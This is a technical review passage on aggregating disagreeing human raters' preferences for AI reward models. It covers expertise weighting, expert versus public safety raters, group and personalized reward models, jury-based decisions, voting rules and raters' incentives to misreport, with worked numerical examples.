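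The log-odds weights are then +1.39 for the eight and −1.39 for the two. A negative weight turns a vote for "unsafe" into evidence for "safe", so the two raters' objections to the jokes count as evidence that the jokes are safe. All ten votes now favor "safe", and its probability rises above 99.999%. In the next round the eight get an accuracy of essentially 1 and the two get essentially 0.

Using full confusion matrices weakens the result but doesn't reverse it. Suppose there are 100 borderline jokes, plus 100 plainly safe and 100 plainly unsafe ones that all ten raters label alike. The method estimates that the two raters wrongly flag half of all safe jokes. Huang and colleagues score reliability by averaging a rater's accuracy over the possible true labels. On that score, the two raters get 0.75 and the other eight get 1.

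The calculation gives the same result whether the two raters are overcautious or are the only people in the pool whom the jokes insult. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) argues that treating disagreement as noise silences minority views on subjective tasks such as judging toxicity. Common measures of data quality make this worse, because a project can raise its agreement score by removing the raters who dissent.

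Weighting raters by agreement can also give real experts low weight. In the medicine example, R wins 58% of all comparisons. A method that takes R to be the right answer would score the nurses as right 10% of the time and the other raters as right 70% of the time, so it would rank the nurses last even though it is meant to find experts. Agreement identifies experts when they agree with one another and other raters' mistakes are spread across different answers, but with only two options, all the mistakes are the same answer.

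The formula with β has a similar problem. The nurses' choices imply that β times the reward gap is +2.20, and the other raters' choices imply −0.85. Three explanations fit these figures equally well:

| Explanation | Reward gap, D minus R | Nurses' β | Other raters' β |
|---|---|---|---|
| D is better | +2.20 | 1 | −0.39 |
| R is better | −0.85 | −2.59 | 1 |
| The groups want different things | +2.20 for nurses, −0.85 for others | 1 | 1 |

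Under each of the first two explanations, one group does worse than guessing. Under the third, neither group has to be mistaken, but a model with a single shared reward can't represent that possibility.

Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, let rationality vary with a rater's background, which can include age and gender. They point out that one cannot separate rationality from reward using choices alone unless part of the rationality function is fixed in advance. They call a rater whose rationality is zero or negative "non-expert or even adversarial". In the medicine example, whoever fixes that part of the function decides whether that description applies to the nurses or to everyone else.

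Asking raters the same question twice would help identify careless ones, who tend to contradict themselves. It would not distinguish a settled misconception from a settled value, because raters answer consistently in both cases. For that, developers need evidence beyond the raters' choices, such as their reasons or their performance on questions with known answers, where such questions exist.

### Trained raters and the public

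Companies often train a small group of raters and treat their labels as the standard, which avoids having to infer expertise. Google researchers compared such raters with the public in two papers using the same ratings, *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2024) and *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025). The second paper released the ratings as the DIVE dataset.

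The dataset contained 1,000 images, each paired with the prompt that had produced it. For each pair, five professional raters trained in safety policy had judged whether it was safe. The researchers then collected ratings from 637 members of the public, spread evenly over 30 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity. About 30 of them rated each pair, scoring from 0 to 4 how harmful they found it and how harmful they thought other people would find it.

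For 25% of the images, most policy raters said "safe" while the public's most common rating indicated harm. The gap was widest for images that showed bias or stereotypes. Of the 450 pairs in that category, the policy raters and two automated safety filters all rated 307 as safe. But policy raters judged some violent images unsafe when the public considered them safe. In the earlier DICES chatbot conversations, the experts' labels also leaned further toward "unsafe" than the public's.

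The 25% is not an estimate for ordinary images, because the researchers deliberately chose pairs that had divided the policy raters, or on which the policy raters disagreed with the person who had submitted the image as unsafe. They also used the higher of each public rater's two scores, which makes the public look stricter. The two groups answered different questions too, since the policy raters applied a policy and the public raters reported how harmful an image seemed.

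That last difference is also the best clue to what the experts knew. They were trained in safety policy, which makes them a good authority on whether an image breaks the rules, but not on whether Argentinians will find a picture of Argentinians demeaning. If the rules barely cover stereotypes, a policy rater who marks a stereotyped image as safe may be applying them correctly, so the researchers suggest that the disagreements may point to gaps in the policy.

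Who looks inexpert therefore depends on the choice of standard. Measured against the policy raters' labels, Latinx raters were the least accurate ethnic group in the 2024 analysis. This accuracy reflects how closely their judgments matched the policy, so it would be a mistake to use it to give them a low expertise weight for judging bias. The researchers also had no demographic information about the policy raters, so they could not tell how much of the gap came from training. Perhaps a more diverse group with the same training would have flagged more of the biased images.

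Replacing the policy raters with members of the public wouldn't produce a single standard either. The public raters agreed with one another only weakly (0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement). The policy raters were more consistent, but they still split on about 22% of the images in the larger collection from which the 1,000 came.

### Telling a model to act as an expert

Telling a language model that it is an expert might cost less than asking a real one, but it can make the model less accurate. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, tested this on six open models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, accuracy fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with a short description of an expert and 66.3% with a long one.

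The same kind of prompt did improve the models' writing style and make them better at extracting information and refusing harmful requests. When the researchers told a model to act as a safety monitor, it refused 70.9% of attacks in one jailbreak test, up from 53.2%. These are small models, and stronger ones may lose less accuracy. But the results suggest an expert persona mainly changes how a model responds, and a more professional answer could easily pass for a more knowledgeable one.

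## Reward models for groups and for individuals

Expertise weights help when one response really is better than the other. When raters simply want different things, developers can instead train a reward model whose scores depend on the group or the person. How much this could help depends on how sharply preferences diverge. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) use a simple game to work out the most it could help. A player picks one of two responses, and a randomly drawn user judges it. A player who has to pick before meeting the user does best by always giving the more popular response, while one who meets the user first can give the response that user is more likely to prefer.

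In the medicine example, giving everyone R satisfies 58% of raters. Giving D to nurses and R to the rest satisfies 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 70% = 74%. If two equal-sized groups prefer a response 59% and 41% of the time, knowing a rater's group raises the share satisfied from 50% to 59%. If they prefer it 90% and 60% of the time, knowing the group doesn't raise the share, because the same response is best for both.

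A real system falls short of these limits, because it has to learn the preferences from limited data and then work out whose preferences apply to a new user.

### A separate model for each declared group

The simplest design is to ask raters which group they belong to and train one reward model on each group's choices. Ali and colleagues did the equivalent with DPO by training on women's and men's ratings separately. New users are easy to place because they only have to name their group, though their answer may be false.

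The main drawback of training a separate reward model for each group is that each model learns from only a fraction of the data. Suppose two groups of equal size answer a single question. Estimating each group's preference from its own members is noisy. Pooling the groups halves the variance but introduces an error equal to half the difference between them. If the groups differ by 18 points, separate estimates become more accurate once each group has about 15 raters. If they differ by 6 points, each group needs about 140. Real reward models share information across questions, which changes these numbers, but small differences between groups still take a lot of data to learn.

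The list of groups is also fixed in advance. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) point out in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* that supporting a new kind of user typically requires collecting more data and training another model.

### Mixtures that discover groups

The groups that people declare may not be the ones that best explain their choices. A mixture model assumes instead that choices come from K unknown groups and learns the groups and their rewards together. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, write the chance of a choice as

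P(y₁ over y₂ | x) = Σₖ fₖ(x) / (1 + exp(−[rₖ(x, y₁) − rₖ(x, y₂)])).

Here rₖ is the reward function of hidden group k, and fₖ(x) is that group's weight on request x. The weights add up to 1. Training maximizes the probability of the recorded choices, with a penalty that keeps any one group from getting all the weight. The data can be ordinary comparisons with no record of who made them.

Choices on a single question can't reveal the groups. If D wins 42% of comparisons, the raters might be a mixture of nurses and others, or they might each prefer D 42% of the time. MiCRo can separate groups only because it fits the same few reward functions to choices on thousands of requests.

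In a second stage, a small network called a router sets the weights from the request and a short text about what the user wants. For each training example, the method multiplies each reward function's weight by exp(−loss/τ), where the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the function gave to the actual choice and τ controls how much the weights change. It then rescales the weights to sum to 1 and trains the router to reproduce them. Suppose two functions have equal weight and gave probabilities of 80% and 40% to the actual choice. With τ at 1, their new weights are 0.67 and 0.33. Fifty labeled examples per attribute were enough for most of the improvement. A new user supplies a text rather than a set of choices.

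The "groups" in these experiments were qualities of a response, such as humor or scientific rigor, rather than groups of people. On RPR, a test with nine such qualities, MiCRo predicted 82.2% of choices and a single reward model 65.9%. Much of that gap seems to come from the training data. The researchers mixed labels for different qualities and removed the pairs on which all the qualities agreed, so the single model learned from contradictory labels that it could not separate by quality. When they trained both models on a large general collection of preferences instead, MiCRo scored 81.1% on the same test and the single model 80.0%.

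Nobody decides in advance what the discovered reward functions will represent, and Shen and colleagues warn that some may encode harmful preferences. They suggest testing each one on safety data and switching off any that favor unsafe responses.

PAL, the method of Chen and colleagues, does use a record of who made each choice. It learns K prototypes, which are points that each represent a typical set of preferences, and describes every user as a blend of them. In one version, user u has an ideal point

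aᵤ = Σₖ wᵤₖ pₖ,

where pₖ is prototype k and the user's weights wᵤₖ are at least 0 and add up to 1. A response scores higher the closer it lies to the ideal point, after a shared network has mapped both into the same space. To place a new user, developers keep the prototypes fixed and fit only the K weights. Chen and colleagues proved, for a simplified version, that the number of choices needed from each new user grows with K rather than with the much larger number of dimensions used to describe a response.

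Using ten of each new user's choices between summaries of Reddit posts, PAL correctly predicted 91.6% of their other choices, while an earlier personalized method predicted about 55%. But the preferences were artificial. One group always preferred the longer summary and the other always preferred the shorter one, so a single choice is almost enough to identify a user's group.

The evidence from real preferences is weaker. On Pick-a-Pic, a collection of people's choices between generated images, PAL scored 70.0% and the previous best model 68.0% when both were trained on the same version of the data. But PAL beat the previous best even with K set to 1, which treats all users alike, so the improvement is not evidence that personalization helped. Chen and colleagues suspect that strict instructions to raters had removed much of the disagreement from existing datasets, because raters who follow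 a rubric apply its criteria instead of expressing their own preferences.

PAL fails for users who lie outside the range of the prototypes. If every prototype favors at least some caution, no blend of them can represent a user who dislikes it.

### Training for the worst-served group

Developers can also use group reward functions to train one language model for everyone, which removes the need to place users at all. MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, aims to do as well as possible for the group that fares worst. According to Barreto and colleagues, it first sorts choices into groups and fits a reward function to each by expectation-maximization, the same kind of alternating procedure that Dawid and Skene used. It then looks for the language model π that achieves

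max over π of { min over g of E[r_g(x, y)] − λ KL(π ‖ π₀) }.

The first term is the lowest average reward that any group g would give to π's responses. The second is the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model π₀, with strength λ.

Because the Bradley-Terry formula fixes only the gap between two rewards, developers have to decide where each group's zero point lies before they can say which group is worst off. In the medicine example, leaving aside the penalty, that decision changes how often the trained model gives D:

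| Where each group's zero lies | Nurses' rewards for D and R | Other raters' rewards for D and R | How often the model gives D |
|---|---|---|---|
| At response R | 2.20 and 0 | −0.85 and 0 | 0% |
| At the response the group likes less | 2.20 and 0 | 0 and 0.85 | 28% |
| Halfway between the two responses | 1.10 and −1.10 | −0.43 and 0.43 | 50% |

Each row fits the raters' choices equally well. A rule meant to protect the worst-served group therefore depends on a comparison between groups that can't be drawn from those choices.

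Group robust preference optimization, also from 2024, applies the same idea to DPO. Its raters declare their groups, and it seeks

min over π of { max over g of L_g(π) },

where L_g is the average DPO loss on group g's choices. Training repeatedly shifts weight toward the groups with the highest losses. The loss depends only on gaps between rewards, so there is no zero point to choose.

Suppose such a model predicts that D wins with probability q. The nurses' loss is −0.9 ln q − 0.1 ln(1 − q), and the other raters' is −0.3 ln q − 0.7 ln(1 − q). The larger of the two losses is smallest when q is 50%, however many nurses there are. With a pooled model, recruiting more nurses can change the result. However, a group that answers at random has the same effect as a group that disagrees. No model can predict coin flips with a loss below 0.69, so the random group stays among the worst-served, and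 q stays at 50% on this question even if every other group strongly prefers D.

Both methods produce a compromise. In the medicine example, a model that gives D half the time suits neither the nurses nor the other raters very well.

### Encoding a person's past choices

Variational preference learning (VPL), by Poddar and colleagues, needs no groups. It needs several choices from each rater, and it turns them into a short list of numbers, z, called a latent vector. One network, the encoder, reads a user's past choices and outputs a mean and a variance for each number in z. A second network takes a response together with a z drawn from that distribution and outputs a reward. Training adjusts both networks to maximize

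E[log P(y₁ over y₂ | x, z)] − λ KL(q(z | Cᵤ) ‖ N(0, I)),

where y₁ is the response the user chose, Cᵤ is the set of the user's other choices, and q is the encoder's distribution. The first term rewards accurate predictions. The second is a penalty that pulls every user's distribution toward the same standard normal distribution.

A new user answers between two and eight questions from a fixed survey, and the encoder produces z from the answers without further training. The variance measures how uncertain the user's placement is, which helps in choosing the next question. In simulated robot tasks, asking the most informative questions gave the same performance with half as many questions.

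Poddar and colleagues tested VPL on a set of responses that GPT-4 had scored for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. They simulated users who each cared about one quality. With two types of user, VPL based on the small language model GPT-2 correctly predicted 74.8% of choices, against 49.8% for a pooled model. With four types, VPL predicted 61.5% and the pooled model 53.5%. The researchers had removed comparisons on which all the types agreed, which left the pooled model little to learn. They named the lack of large, realistic datasets as a key limitation.

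Two years later, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that VPL can stop using z altogether, which statisticians call posterior collapse. If the reward network can predict most choices from the text of the responses, z improves its accuracy only slightly. Training can then remove the penalty by giving every user the standard normal distribution. This makes z pure noise, and VPL in effect becomes a pooled reward model.

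Kim and Kim tested two Llama models with four types of user, and this happened at all three penalty strengths they tried. No number in z varied appreciably between users, and VPL's accuracy of about 57% matched that of a pooled model.

Their remedy uses a symmetry in preference data. For each user, they construct a fictitious opposite who makes the reverse of every choice. A useful encoder should place the two at mirror-image points, with the means reversed in sign and the variances unchanged. They therefore add a loss that is smallest when this holds:

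½[1 + cos(μ, μ′)] + η · ½[1 − cos(ℓ, ℓ′)].

Here μ and ℓ are the user's means and log-variances, μ′ and ℓ′ are those of the opposite, and cos is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for those that point in opposite directions. If the choices don't affect the encoder's output, μ equals μ′ and the first part of the loss is at its maximum.

The full method, which also changes how z feeds into the reward, never collapsed in these tests. With four types of user it raised accuracy to about 62%, but with two types it gained only about 1 point over the pooled model. The two-type results show that avoiding collapse doesn't guarantee a meaningful gain in accuracy. At the middle penalty strength, about 90% of the numbers in VPL's z varied between users, but these differences barely helped to predict users' choices, and VPL's accuracy was within about a tenth of a point of the pooled model's.

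The pooled model's accuracy on two types was 62% in Kim and Kim's test and 50% in the earlier experiments, which suggests that their test included more comparisons on which the types agree. If so, personalization had less room to improve accuracy, and the test may be closer to the situation with real users.

Developers can skip the encoder and put a user's past choices into a language model's prompt. Barreto and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, giving each model ten choices by a simulated user. Their own method, which fits a few weights to the same ten choices, was more accurate for two of the three users and about as accurate for the third.

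Sun and colleagues argue that inferring a user's preferences from choices in a prompt has a fundamental limit. They prove that a simple one-layer model doing this can mispredict some new users even after seeing unlimited choices. They avoid the problem by adding response times, since people tend to decide faster when their preference is stronger. But the proof covers only that simple model. With the same features and enough varied choices, ordinary logistic regression would recover the user's weights. The choices therefore contain enough information, and the limit comes from how the model processes them.

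### Fitting a few weights per person

Low-rank models keep nearly everything shared and give each person a handful of weights. The method LoRe, which Bose and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses the reward

rᵤ(x, y) = e(x, y) · V · wᵤ.

An existing language model or reward model turns the request and response into a list of numbers, e(x, y), often several thousand long. The matrix V, learned from everyone's choices, reduces that list to K scores. The user's weights wᵤ set how much each score counts. If K is 8, fitting the model to a new user means finding eight weights. Barreto and colleagues use the same structure but train a network to produce the K scores, which they call reward features. Because the features stay fixed for a new user, finding the weights is an ordinary logistic regression.

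Suppose K is 2, and the shared part of the model scores responses on detail and on caution. (Learned features seldom have such tidy meanings.) A new user makes ten choices:

- In five pairs, one response is 1 point more detailed and equally cautious. The user picks it four times.
- In the other five pairs, one response is 1 point more detailed and also 1 point more cautious. The user picks it twice.

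The reward gap is w₁ in the first five pairs and w₁ + w₂ in the rest. Because there are two kinds of pair and two weights, the best fit matches the observed shares exactly. That gives w₁ = ln(4/1) = 1.39 and w₁ + w₂ = ln(2/3) = −0.41, so w₂ = −1.79. The positive w₁ means this user likes detail, and the negative w₂ means they dislike caution.

Suppose that in the medicine example, D is 1 point more detailed than R and 1 point less cautious. The gap is w₁ − w₂ = 3.18, so the model predicts a 96% probability that the user will prefer D. If the user had picked the more detailed response three times instead of four in the first set, the prediction would have been 77%. The standard error of the gap is about 2.4, so these ten choices don't rule out a user who prefers R. If the user had picked the more detailed response all five times, w₁ would have grown without limit. Developers usually add a penalty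 on large weights to prevent this.

LoRe also requires the weights to be at least 0 and to add up to 1, so with the same two features it could never count caution against a response. Its best fit for this user would put all the weight on detail, which gives D a 73% chance. V would need a column for lack of caution to represent the user properly.

Barreto and colleagues tested reward features on simulated users with different mixtures of four qualities. When the training raters had similar preferences, adaptation helped little for two of the three test users, because the majority view already predicted their choices fairly well. When the training raters had opposed preferences, the pooled model did no better than chance, while reward features stayed about as accurate as before.

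The researchers also used eight public reward models as stand-ins for raters. Adaptation matched or beat the pooled model once it had enough choices to learn from. But the researchers kept only comparisons on which at least three of the eight models disagreed with the majority, so the result doesn't show how much adaptation would help on ordinary requests.

### Testing the personal part on real people

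In most of these experiments, the researchers had set the users' preferences themselves, so they knew that preferences differed between users. Two datasets allow a test on real people because they record who made each choice. PRISM, which Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, has feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries on chatbot responses. Community Alignment has choices by 15,000 people in five countries.

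Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, designed a low-rank model to measure the value of the personal part separately. They split each user's weights in two:

wᵤ = w̄ + δᵤ.

The first part, w̄, is the same for everyone, and δᵤ is user u's deviation from it. Setting every δᵤ to zero after training gives all users the same reward model, and the resulting change in accuracy shows how much the deviations contributed.

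On Community Alignment, the personal weights had no measurable benefit, changing accuracy by −0.07 percentage points with a standard deviation of 0.19 points across runs. The model beat the existing reward model it was built on by 3.0 points, reaching about 67%, but the whole gain came from the shared weights. Removing the penalty on personal weights made no difference, and neither did keeping only the 37 users with at least 250 comparisons each. On PRISM, weights fitted to a user predicted that user's choices no better than weights fitted to another user chosen at random.

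Personal weights didn't help new users either. Eldagla and colleagues held back 60 people from Community Alignment, kept the shared part fixed, and fitted each person's deviation to between 5 and 50 of their comparisons:

| Comparisons per new user | Accuracy with shared weights only | Accuracy after fitting the user |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% |
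| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% |

The losses are about as large as the variation between runs, so they could be due to chance, but there is no sign of a gain. With few comparisons, the fitted weights probably reflect chance. In the example, changing one choice out of ten similarly moved the prediction from 96% to 77%.

A null result like this could mean that the method can't find personal preferences even when they exist, so the researchers tested it on preferences they had planted. They created 60 simulated users who often disagreed about the same responses. A user's own weights predicted that user's held-out choices 40 points better than another user's weights did. The researchers also altered PRISM's numerical representations of responses so that half of the users favored one direction and half the opposite. With 15 comparisons per user, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, so PRISM has enough data per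 person to reveal a strong, clear-cut division between users.

These two checks are less conclusive than they look, because the researchers defined the planted preferences using the same numerical representation that the model takes as input. The checks show that the fitting procedure works when the representation contains what users care about, but not that it contains what real people disagree about. The representation comes from a reward model trained to give each response a single score for everybody, and such training does little to preserve features on which people disagree.

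The study used only one reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B. It took 200 people from Community Alignment who each had at least 50 usable comparisons in English, which probably removed much of the variation between countries. PRISM covers more people but has only about 15 comparisons for each. Eldagla and colleagues accept that they could have missed weaker preferences, or ones that the representation encodes differently. Still, the main test on Community Alignment had about 9,000 held-out comparisons, so a gain of several points should have been visible.

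LoRe did worse than the shared model. It fitted 99.5% of its training choices but predicted only about 61% of new ones, which suggests that it had memorized the training data. Its accuracy on new choices was 3.2 points below that of the reward model it was built on.

Bose and colleagues originally reported much higher accuracies for LoRe. Eldagla and colleagues attribute the difference to a bug in the published code, and say that private correspondence with LoRe's developers supports this. The code stored chosen responses as plain text but rejected ones as lists, so the rejected text contained extra brackets and quotation marks. A model could identify the rejected response from this punctuation without learning anything about preferences. Correcting the formatting lowered accuracy on held-out comparisons from about 98% to about 59%, roughly the level of the original reward model.

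Another comparison from 2026 points mostly the same way. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, ran several methods on PRISM, on the real raters of the Reddit summaries, and on PersonalLLM, whose users are simulated. Their own method, VRF, resembles a low-rank model but describes each user by a distribution, as VPL does, and gives less weight in training to comparisons on which it is unsure of the user's reward. The percentages are averages over users seen in training and new users:

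| Method | PersonalLLM, most varied users | Reddit summaries | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | 90.4 | 60.9 | 60.1 |
| VPL | 86.6 | 57.7 | 59.2 |
| PAL | 89.0 | 61.2 | 60.8 |
| LoRe | 89.0 | 61.7 | 60.0 |
| VRF | 95.3 | 62.9 | 61.8 |

On PRISM, the three earlier personalized methods came within a point of the pooled model. LoRe's 60.0% is also close to the corrected figure and far from 98%. On PersonalLLM, all three did worse than pooling even though the users' preferences varied by design, so a personalized method may fail to learn real differences between users.

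VRF is the exception, beating the pooled model by 1.7 points on PRISM. That gain is larger than the variation between runs, and VRF's predicted probabilities were also closer to the actual frequencies. But Lee and colleagues did not report results with a user's weights replaced by the average user's or somebody else's, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from modeling individual users. When they trained VRF with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, its accuracy on PRISM fell to 58.2%, below the pooled model. The new loss might help by using each user's weights well, or by making the model less confident about comparisons that are hard to predict for anyone.

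The training methods also differed. Lee and colleagues trained all of a small language model on the preference data, so it could learn new features, while Eldagla and colleagues kept a larger one fixed. If personal preferences in PRISM depend on features that a fixed reward model has discarded, both results could be right. Running the test with deviations set to zero on a fully trained model would help settle the question. For now, the evidence for individual reward models comes mainly from simulated users, and any advantage for real users looks small.

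### A set of reward functions without rater labels

Developers can represent disagreement without knowing who disagrees. In the pairwise calibration method of Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, training produces a set of reward functions, each with a weight, and no record of raters' identities or groups. The set is calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the functions that score y₁ higher equals the share of raters who prefer y₁:

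Σₖ αₖ · 1[rₖ(x, y₁) > rₖ(x, y₂)] = share of raters who prefer y₁.

αₖ is the weight of function k, and the bracket equals 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. In the medicine example, functions with a total weight of 42% would score D higher, whereas a pooled model scores R higher for everyone.

The method needs an estimate of how raters split on each pair, which usually means asking several people the same question. It doesn't need many answers from each rater, so it suits data in which each made only a few choices. The researchers proved that a small set of functions can come close to calibration even when the population is very diverse.

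Calibration does not constrain which views occur together in one person. Suppose raters split evenly on whether a medical answer should give a dosing range, and evenly on whether it should be brief. The people who want the dosing range might be the same people who want brevity, or the two preferences might be unrelated. A calibrated set could match both splits in either case, so a reward function in the set may combine views that few raters hold together. The weights also do not show which function suits a new user, so a selector still has to pick one.

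## Juries of modelled raters, voting rules and raters who misreport

A selector can use several reward functions together for a request instead of picking one. A jury is a chosen set of modeled raters whose predicted judgments a program combines into one decision. That decision depends on which modeled raters are chosen, the rule for combining their judgments, and whether the real raters answered honestly.

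### Choosing a jury

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, built a system of this kind to decide whether online comments are toxic. Their dataset had 107,620 comments and 17,280 raters. Five people had scored each comment from 0 (not toxic) to 4. The system works as follows:

1. A model learns to predict the score that each rater in the dataset would give to a new comment. It uses the text, the rater's identity and traits such as gender, race and politics.
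2. A practitioner, such as a forum moderator, specifies the jury by assigning traits to its seats, usually 12 of them.
3. For each new comment, the program draws 100 random juries that fit the specification and predicts every juror's score.
4. It averages the scores within each jury and takes the median of the 100 averages. A result of 1 or more counts as toxic.

Taking the median protects the verdict against a few badly modeled jurors, but not against an error that affects most of them.

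A standard classifier, which gives each comment one score for everybody, missed individual raters' scores by 0.90 points on average. Adding the raters' traits reduced the error to 0.81, and adding their identities reduced it to 0.61. Most of the gain came from knowing the individual, which was possible because every rater had already scored at least 20 comments. The improvement was largest for Black raters, for whom the error fell from 1.12 points with the standard classifier to 0.65 with the jury model.

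To see what juries people would choose, the researchers asked moderators from Discord, Reddit and similar sites to compose one for a fictional platform, and analyzed 16 of the results. The non-White share rose 2.9-fold, from 26% of the raters behind a typical comment in the dataset to about three quarters of the jurors. The non-binary share rose 31.5-fold, from at most 3% of the original raters. Most moderators said they wanted diversity or equal representation, and ten gave extra seats to groups that the sample comments had targeted.

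On average, these juries reversed 13.6% of the standard classifier's decisions. Pairs of raters disagreed more often about the comments with reversed decisions (46.4% of the time) than about the rest (37.2%).

The 13.6% probably overstates the effect of the moderators' choices, because the jury system also uses a better model. Its error in predicting the average score from a comment's ten actual raters was 0.27, against 0.41 for the standard classifier. Some decisions would therefore have changed even if the moderators had kept the dataset's original mix of raters. Running the jury model with that mix would have isolated the effect of their choices.

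A single seat can still decide a close case. Suppose the model predicts an average score of 0.8 from one group and 1.5 from another. A jury with nine members of the first group and three of the second averages 0.975, so the comment stays up. With eight and four, the average is 1.03 and the comment counts as toxic. Gordon and colleagues recommend that organizations publish their juries' composition, since anyone allowed to compose a jury could exclude a group. Their system can also search for the smallest change in composition that would reverse a verdict.

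### Electing a response

Personalized reward models can use very different scales for different people, which makes jurors' scores harder to average. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) avoids this problem by using only each juror's ranking, which stays the same if all of that juror's rewards double.

Freedman's pipeline starts with a low-rank reward model, which gives each rater a few personal weights. A language model then writes several candidate responses, each juror's reward function ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. When society's values change, developers collect a small set of comparisons from new raters, fit only those raters' weights and add the raters to the pool of jurors. The goal is to avoid tying the system to the values of the year it was trained.

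The voting rule can decide the result. Suppose 11 jurors rank four responses:

| Jurors | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | W | Y | Z | X |
| 3 | X | Z | Y | W |
| 3 | Z | Y | X | W |
| 1 | Y | X | W | Z |

Four common rules elect four different responses:

- Plurality elects the response with the most first places. W wins with four, although six of the 11 jurors rank it last.
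- Under Borda count, with its one point for every rival ranked lower, Y wins with 20 points, ahead of Z with 19, X with 14 and W with 13.
- Copeland's rule counts head-to-head wins. Z wins all three of its contests, beating both W and Y by 6 to 5 and X by 7 to 4.
- Instant runoff removes the response with the fewest first places, passes its ballots to the next choice, and repeats until one response has a majority. Y goes out first and its ballot passes to X. Z goes out next, and its three ballots also pass to X because Y has already gone. X beats W by 7 to 4.

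Freedman mainly uses instant runoff because near-copies of a response can't change its result. Conitzer and colleagues show how near-copies can change a plurality vote, using the example of a group choosing a restaurant. If 52% prefer the Chinese restaurant to the Indian one, the Chinese restaurant wins. But if someone lists its two floors as separate options, its supporters may split into 26% and 26%, and the Indian restaurant wins with 48%. Borda count has the same weakness. Language models often produce several versions of the same answer, so a rule with this weakness could easily reject the most popular one.

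To test the pipeline, Freedman simulated jurors from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. Freedman set by hand how much each population valued six moral concerns, such as care, equality, authority and purity, and didn't use historical data. Juries of 30 voted on responses to questions about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft, and Freedman repeated each vote with 200 random juries. The response elected most often was the same under all four rules in 7 of 9 cases when the jurors all came from one period, but in only 1 of 3 when the juries mixed all three periods.

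Freedman suggests that the choice of rule may matter more when jurors come from diverse groups, but the individual cases fit this less well. The 20th-century jurors agreed with one another barely more than the mixed jurors did, yet all four rules elected the same response on every question. The rules disagreed twice in single-period juries, both times with 21st-century jurors, whose rankings were much more alike. Twelve cases with invented jurors are too few to show when the choice of rule will matter.

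The random draw of jurors also affected the result. On the marriage question, the mixed jury's most frequent winner under instant runoff won only 41% of the 200 votes, so another 30 jurors from the same populations would often have picked a different winner.

Real raters would also be harder to model. The simulated jurors judged by the same kind of formula that the pipeline fits, which helped the fitted models order 86% to 91% of response pairs correctly. Eldagla and colleagues found no measurable benefit from personal weights when modelling real people's choices. A jury of models fitted to real raters might cast nearly identical ballots, or ballots that differ mostly by chance.

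Freedman also works out how quickly a jury goes out of date. Suppose it consists of the raters recruited in the last ω rounds, and the population's values move by at most δ between rounds. The average juror joined (ω − 1)/2 rounds ago, so jurors' outdated values can put the jury at most (ω − 1)δ/2 away from the current population. Using only recent recruits reduces this error but leaves fewer jurors to represent the population.

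### Why exaggeration pays

In the example with 11 jurors, Y wins the Borda count by one point. One of the three jurors who prefer Z could make Z win by moving Y from second place to last, which would cut Y's total to 18 against Z's 19. A modeled juror won't do this on its own, but the rater it imitates could cause it to cast the same ballot by choosing against Y in every comparison. Ordinary pooled training implicitly follows the Borda count, so it gives raters the same incentive.

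*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) recommends rules that are harder to manipulate, such as those that always elect the response that beats every rival head to head, if there is one. Copeland's rule is one of these, and no single juror in the example could gain by lying under it. But Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that, with three or more options, every voting rule that can elect any of them and isn't a dictatorship will sometimes reward a dishonest vote.

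Ratings on a scale can be less vulnerable to misreporting, depending on how developers combine them. Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which three raters honestly score a response 3, 6 and 6 out of 10, for an average of 5. If the first rater reports 0 instead of 3, the average falls to 4, which is closer to that rater's honest score. The median is 6 in both cases, so the rater would gain nothing by misreporting if developers used it instead.

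The median doesn't reward exaggeration because a rater whose score is already below it can't lower it by reporting a lower score, and a rater above it can't raise it by reporting a higher one. If two raters report 5 and 7, the third can move the median anywhere from 5 to 7. A third rater who believes the score should be 3 and reports 3 gets 5, the closest available result. Reporting 0 also gives 5, and reporting 8 gives 7, which is worse. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, show that in every method that never rewards lying, as with the median, the other raters' reports determine which results are possible, and an honest report gets the rater the best of them.

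Raters can exaggerate in comparisons too, even though each comparison is only a choice between two responses. A rater whose rewards for the two responses differ by 1 would normally pick the better one only 73% of the time, so by picking it every time they appear to have a far stronger preference.

### How much damage one rater can do

A method is strategyproof if no rater can get a better result by misreporting, whatever the other raters do. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, proved that two existing methods for diverse preferences are not strategyproof. One maximizes raters' average reward, and the other, MaxMin-RLHF, maximizes the reward of the worst-served group.

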